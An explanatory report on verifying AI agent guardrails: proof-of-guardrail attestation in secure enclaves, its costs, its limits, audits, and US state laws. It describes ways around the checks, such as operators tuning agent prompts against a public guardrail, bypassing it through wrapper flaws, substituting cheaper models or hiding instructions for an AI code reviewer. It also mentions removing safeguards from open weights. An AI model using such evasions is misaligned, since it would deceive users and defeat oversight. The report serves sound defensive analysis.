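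The Alliance's first major proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents involving AI agents. Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would have 72 hours to notify affected customers. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses confidentially, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations. The confidentiality fits reasonably well with a campaign for openness, since the reports may describe unrepaired flaws.

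The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents SAFE as a draft for public comment. Companies may hesitate to hand over such damaging records. The AI company TinyFish compares SAFE with the American system for reporting aviation near misses, which has received more than a million reports. In that system, NASA holds the data and removes the names, and people who file reports have legal protection from enforcement. SAFE offers no such immunity, so a company that reported its agent's mistake could be giving regulators or injured customers evidence against it.

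Many of the members would profit from the policies they recommend. NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run models themselves, and Dell, HPE and Lenovo sell those companies servers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, while Mistral and Reflection AI make open-weight models and would lose business if governments restricted them. In its founding statement, the Alliance asks regulators to treat open models and tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It also argues that open models extend competition to chips, applications and services. NVIDIA already leads the market for AI chips, so it can welcome cheaper and more numerous models at little risk. The members have mostly chosen to open the layers from which they earn least, though their commercial interests don't make the argument wrong.

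The most serious objection is that opening the full stack means releasing the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it for attacks. The founding statement acknowledges this risk but argues that closed systems can be misused too, and that closed weights don't stop determined attackers. It proposes combining openness with strong safeguards, careful evaluation and clear rules against misuse.

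That reply is incomplete because it shows that closed models aren't safe, while the objection is that open models help attackers more. The statement includes no evidence of how much more they help. Rules against misuse are also harder to enforce on people who have downloaded a model, while a company that hosts a closed model can suspend abusive customers.

The objection is much weaker against OpenShell. A criminal who deletes OpenShell from his own computer ends up with an agent without limits, which he could have had by never installing it. OpenShell can also run closed models, so operators can benefit from an open sandbox without accepting the case for open weights. Anthropic, which did not join the Alliance at its launch, is among the more than 100 organisations that Mascellino lists as working with NVIDIA's safety platform.

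## Checking that the published guardrail is the one running

Public code shows what a guardrail would do, but not whether a particular service runs it. An operator can remove most of this uncertainty by building the program from the public source and installing that copy. Users of someone else's agent can't, because they can't inspect the machine it runs on.

Suppose the invoice firm stops running its own agent and hires an online bookkeeping service, which advertises that its agent uses LlamaFirewall. The firm can read LlamaFirewall's code and test its classifier, but the service might have switched the filters off to save money, raised the threshold until they block almost nothing, or installed them wrongly without noticing. The firm could test the filters by emailing the agent a well-known attack phrase, but a refusal might come from the agent's own model rather than the filters, and the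 service could switch the filters off the next day.

Customers have the same problem checking which model a provider is running. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money by running something cheaper than it advertises, such as a smaller model or a shorter context. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the output text alone.

### How proof-of-guardrail works

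*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for operators to prove that a reply passed through a particular public guardrail without revealing the agent. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program is running in that area.

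The method also needs a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from any file or text. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, a user told an OpenClaw bot about $20,000 in savings and asked whether to put all of it into a newly launched token. With the full method, the exchange would go like this:

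1. Before the question arrives, the machine loads the public guardrail into the protected area, along with a public "wrapper" program that carries messages to and from the agent. The hardware records a hash of all this, *m*.
2. The operator loads the private agent. Because the hardware has already recorded *m*, the hash reveals nothing about the agent.
3. The user's question, *x*, goes through the wrapper to the agent, which writes a reply, *r*, advising against the investment. The guardrail checks the question, the reply and any tool calls in between.
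4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the hardware signs a statement containing *m* and *d*.
5. The user receives the reply and the statement, and checks the signature against the hardware provider's published certificate. The user also computes *m* from the public code and *d* from the question and reply on the screen, and compares both with the statement.

If everything matches, the public wrapper and guardrail handled this question and this reply. Jin and colleagues tested the checks by tampering with each part:

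| What they changed | What failed to match | Times detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | *m* | 10 of 10 |
| One byte of the signed statement | The signature | 100 of 100 |
| The reply | *d* | 100 of 100 |

These results confirm that the software makes the comparisons correctly. This was expected, because a good hash and signature make such changes practically impossible to hide. The results provide little evidence about an attacker who looks for a way around the checks.

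The Telegram demonstration used a weaker version in which *d* covers only the reply. A dishonest operator could ask the agent a different question, get a signed reply and present it as the answer to the user's question. That would be hard in this case, because the reply repeats the sum and the name of the token, but it would be easy with a reply such as "Yes, that's safe."

The bot also added a summary containing the line "tee_verified: true". That line is worthless as evidence because any bot can write it. The user has to request the full statement of about 6,500 characters and check it with a separate program. The check takes about five milliseconds, but many users of a chat app won't bother.

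### Delay and cost

Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw on Nitro Enclaves, protected environments in Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They tried two public guardrails, a content filter called Llama Guard 3 and a fact checker called Loki.

| Average time | Ordinary server | Protected server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
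| Loki check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing a reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing a statement took another 0.1 seconds. Times varied a lot from message to message, so the percentages are approximate. A person chatting with a bot would hardly notice the content filter's delay, but the fact checker is slow on any server.

The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. That is 18.5 times as much, mainly because the protected area has to hold the whole system in memory. Over a month, though, the totals are about $140 and $8. A bookkeeping service could easily afford this, but a hobbyist with a free bot might not think it worthwhile.

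### What a valid proof leaves open

A guardrail can run exactly as published and still make the wrong decision. In these tests, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe items, so it would have let through 46 of every 100 with a valid proof attached. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

The method also needs a public guardrail, because the user has to compute *m* from its code. A dishonest operator can therefore test replies against a private copy and keep adjusting the agent's instructions until misleading financial advice passes. Retraining the guardrail privately wouldn't prevent this, because the operator would know about the changes and *m* would no longer match the public code.

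A proof is much more useful for a fixed rule such as the supplier check, because practice doesn't help anyone get past it. The proof would also have to cover the supplier list, so that the firm would know the service was using the right one.

The wrapper has to be sound too. The hardware measures the program when it loads, before the private agent is loaded. OpenClaw can write and run code, so if a flaw in the wrapper let it run commands freely inside the protected area, it could bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest letting operators load only text instructions, not their own programs. That would prevent this bypass for many simple chatbots, but it would rule out agents that depend on custom software.

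Old versions cause a similar problem. An operator running an early release of OpenShell, with its sandbox-escape flaw, could still prove that it was NVIDIA's published code. Users therefore need an up-to-date list of acceptable hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes the list's freshness among the factors that determine an attestation's strength. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on a community of researchers to decide which guardrails are good enough.

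In the experiments, part of the guardrail ran elsewhere, because the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The proof covers the code that made the request, and the wrapper can verify that it has reached the real OpenRouter. But users still have to trust OpenRouter to run the right model, which is the substitution problem Song describes.

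Running such a model inside the protected area would solve this, but it would be slow and expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a Llama model of the same size (8 billion parameters) in a Nitro Enclave. It generated fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on an unprotected graphics chip. They expect protected graphics chips to cut the overhead to about five times. A small classifier such as PromptGuard 2, with roughly a hundredth as many parameters, could probably run in an enclave already.

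### Trusting the hardware provider

Instead of trusting the operator, users have to trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. Here, that means trusting AWS to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. Jin and colleagues see this as a small step, because the operator already depends on AWS to host the agent. But the user may have had no say in that choice.

Some outside evidence supports AWS's claims. In late 2022, AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review the design of Nitro, the system beneath these enclaves (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). Liguori, an AWS vice president, reports in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the reviewers found no design gaps that would undermine the claims they examined, including that AWS staff have no way to log in to the underlying machines. However, a design review can't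 rule out mistakes in the code.

AWS has since gone further on newer machines. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a component that keeps customers' virtual machines separate, and a mathematical proof that its core functions do so. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. It applies to machines with AWS's Graviton5 chips, not to the older type that Jin and colleagues used. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, so it too expects outsiders to want to check its claims.

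Physical access can defeat some of this hardware. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that academic researchers with physical access to Intel and AMD systems extracted their attestation keys. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. The finding doesn't directly concern Nitro, but it shows why physical control of the machine matters. An operator who keeps a server in his own office could steal its key and sign false statements, whereas one who rents from a cloud company would need help from someone inside the data centre.

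Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same process on hardware from several companies, so each user can choose which company to trust. This makes a false statement harder to pass off as true, but it also puts the secret data on more systems, any one of which could leak it if compromised.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust hardware. Song has built a system that lets a provider prove, without revealing a model's weights, that its computation matched the model it had committed to. With one setting, proving the computation of a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip. To limit overhead, the system checks a random sample of the computation. Under its default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. This sampling is enough to catch a provider that uses a cheaper model for a whole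 reply, but not one that tampers with a few words. Nobody appears to have used the system to prove that a guardrail ran.

### Attestation for closed guardrails

A vendor with a closed guardrail can attest to its hash, but a user who has never seen the code can't tell from the hash what the code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses a possible solution: an AI model inside the protected area reads the private code, checks it for known vulnerabilities and backdoors, and gives it a score. The hardware then ties the score to the hash of the inspected code. The score is only as reliable as the AI reviewer, and the vendor could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, much as an attacker hides them in an invoice.

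Schnabl and colleagues test the model instead of reading the code. An auditor loads a private set of tests into the protected area, and the vendor loads its private model. The hardware signs the result and publishes it in a public log. When a user later sends a message, another signed statement confirms that the reply came from the model that produced that result. They built this for safety tests of language models, but it should also work for measuring a guardrail's error rates. OpenAI and Anthropic could use it to let outsiders confirm the error rates of their approval reviewers, which nobody outside the companies can reproduce today.

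The invoice firm would probably also like to know what the guardrail decided. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system, intended for regulators, that turns each user's request into a list of the tools and system calls the agent may use, then blocks anything else. It keeps a signed record of every action and decision. In a bookkeeping service, the record could show that the agent tried to use a forbidden tool and that the monitor stopped it. KNOX runs on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, and the attestations added less than 1% to its running time.

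### Independent audits

An auditor can examine a closed guardrail in person, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone can't produce well-founded trust in the leading AI companies, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to have access to models' internals, training processes, records and staff. With that access, an auditor could read the parts of Claude Code's reviewer instructions that customers can't print. The auditor could also ask how employees chose the cases behind a published error rate, which attestation can't show.

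Companies have voluntarily allowed audits of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards to use in its tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving British and American government teams access at several stages of a model's development. Anthropic changed its defences because of the results, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But in September 2026, as the article's title indicates, Anthropic released a model without first giving the British team access. The team can still find problems after release, but customers will already be using the model.

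An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and say auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds. Anthropic updates Claude Code so often that an annual audit could examine at most a few of a year's releases. By contrast, an operator can produce a new attestation for every reply.

The auditor's independence also matters, because the company being audited usually pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also define four levels of assurance, the top two of which aren't yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only the highest would rule out serious deception. For now, an auditor who has examined a guardrail may still have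 to take the company's word that customers get the same one.

### What Illinois and California require

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires audits of the largest AI companies. The audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

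From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, including its requirement that they follow their own framework. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

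The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that fails to hire an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

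California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, which is part of the law, requires them to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but not to hire an auditor. An earlier version would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

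Both states let companies remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. For example, a company could disclose that it uses a classifier to block requests about biological weapons but withhold how the classifier works. In Illinois, the auditor would be able to read the removed material, but the California section gives no outsider that right.

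These laws concern company-level safety frameworks rather than guardrail code itself, and neither requires a company to publish a guardrail's code, policy, weights or error rates. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a misdirected invoice payment would not count. An auditor would have reason to examine a guardrail mainly when the company's framework relies on it to prevent something that serious.

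Most operators are also far too small for either law to cover. The invoice firm could instead ask its bookkeeping service for a certificate under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits and was the first company authorised to do them, says the standard includes technical tests of a product's guardrails. But a certificate can't confirm which guardrail the service is running months later, so the firm could reasonably ask for an attestation too, at least for the supplier check.
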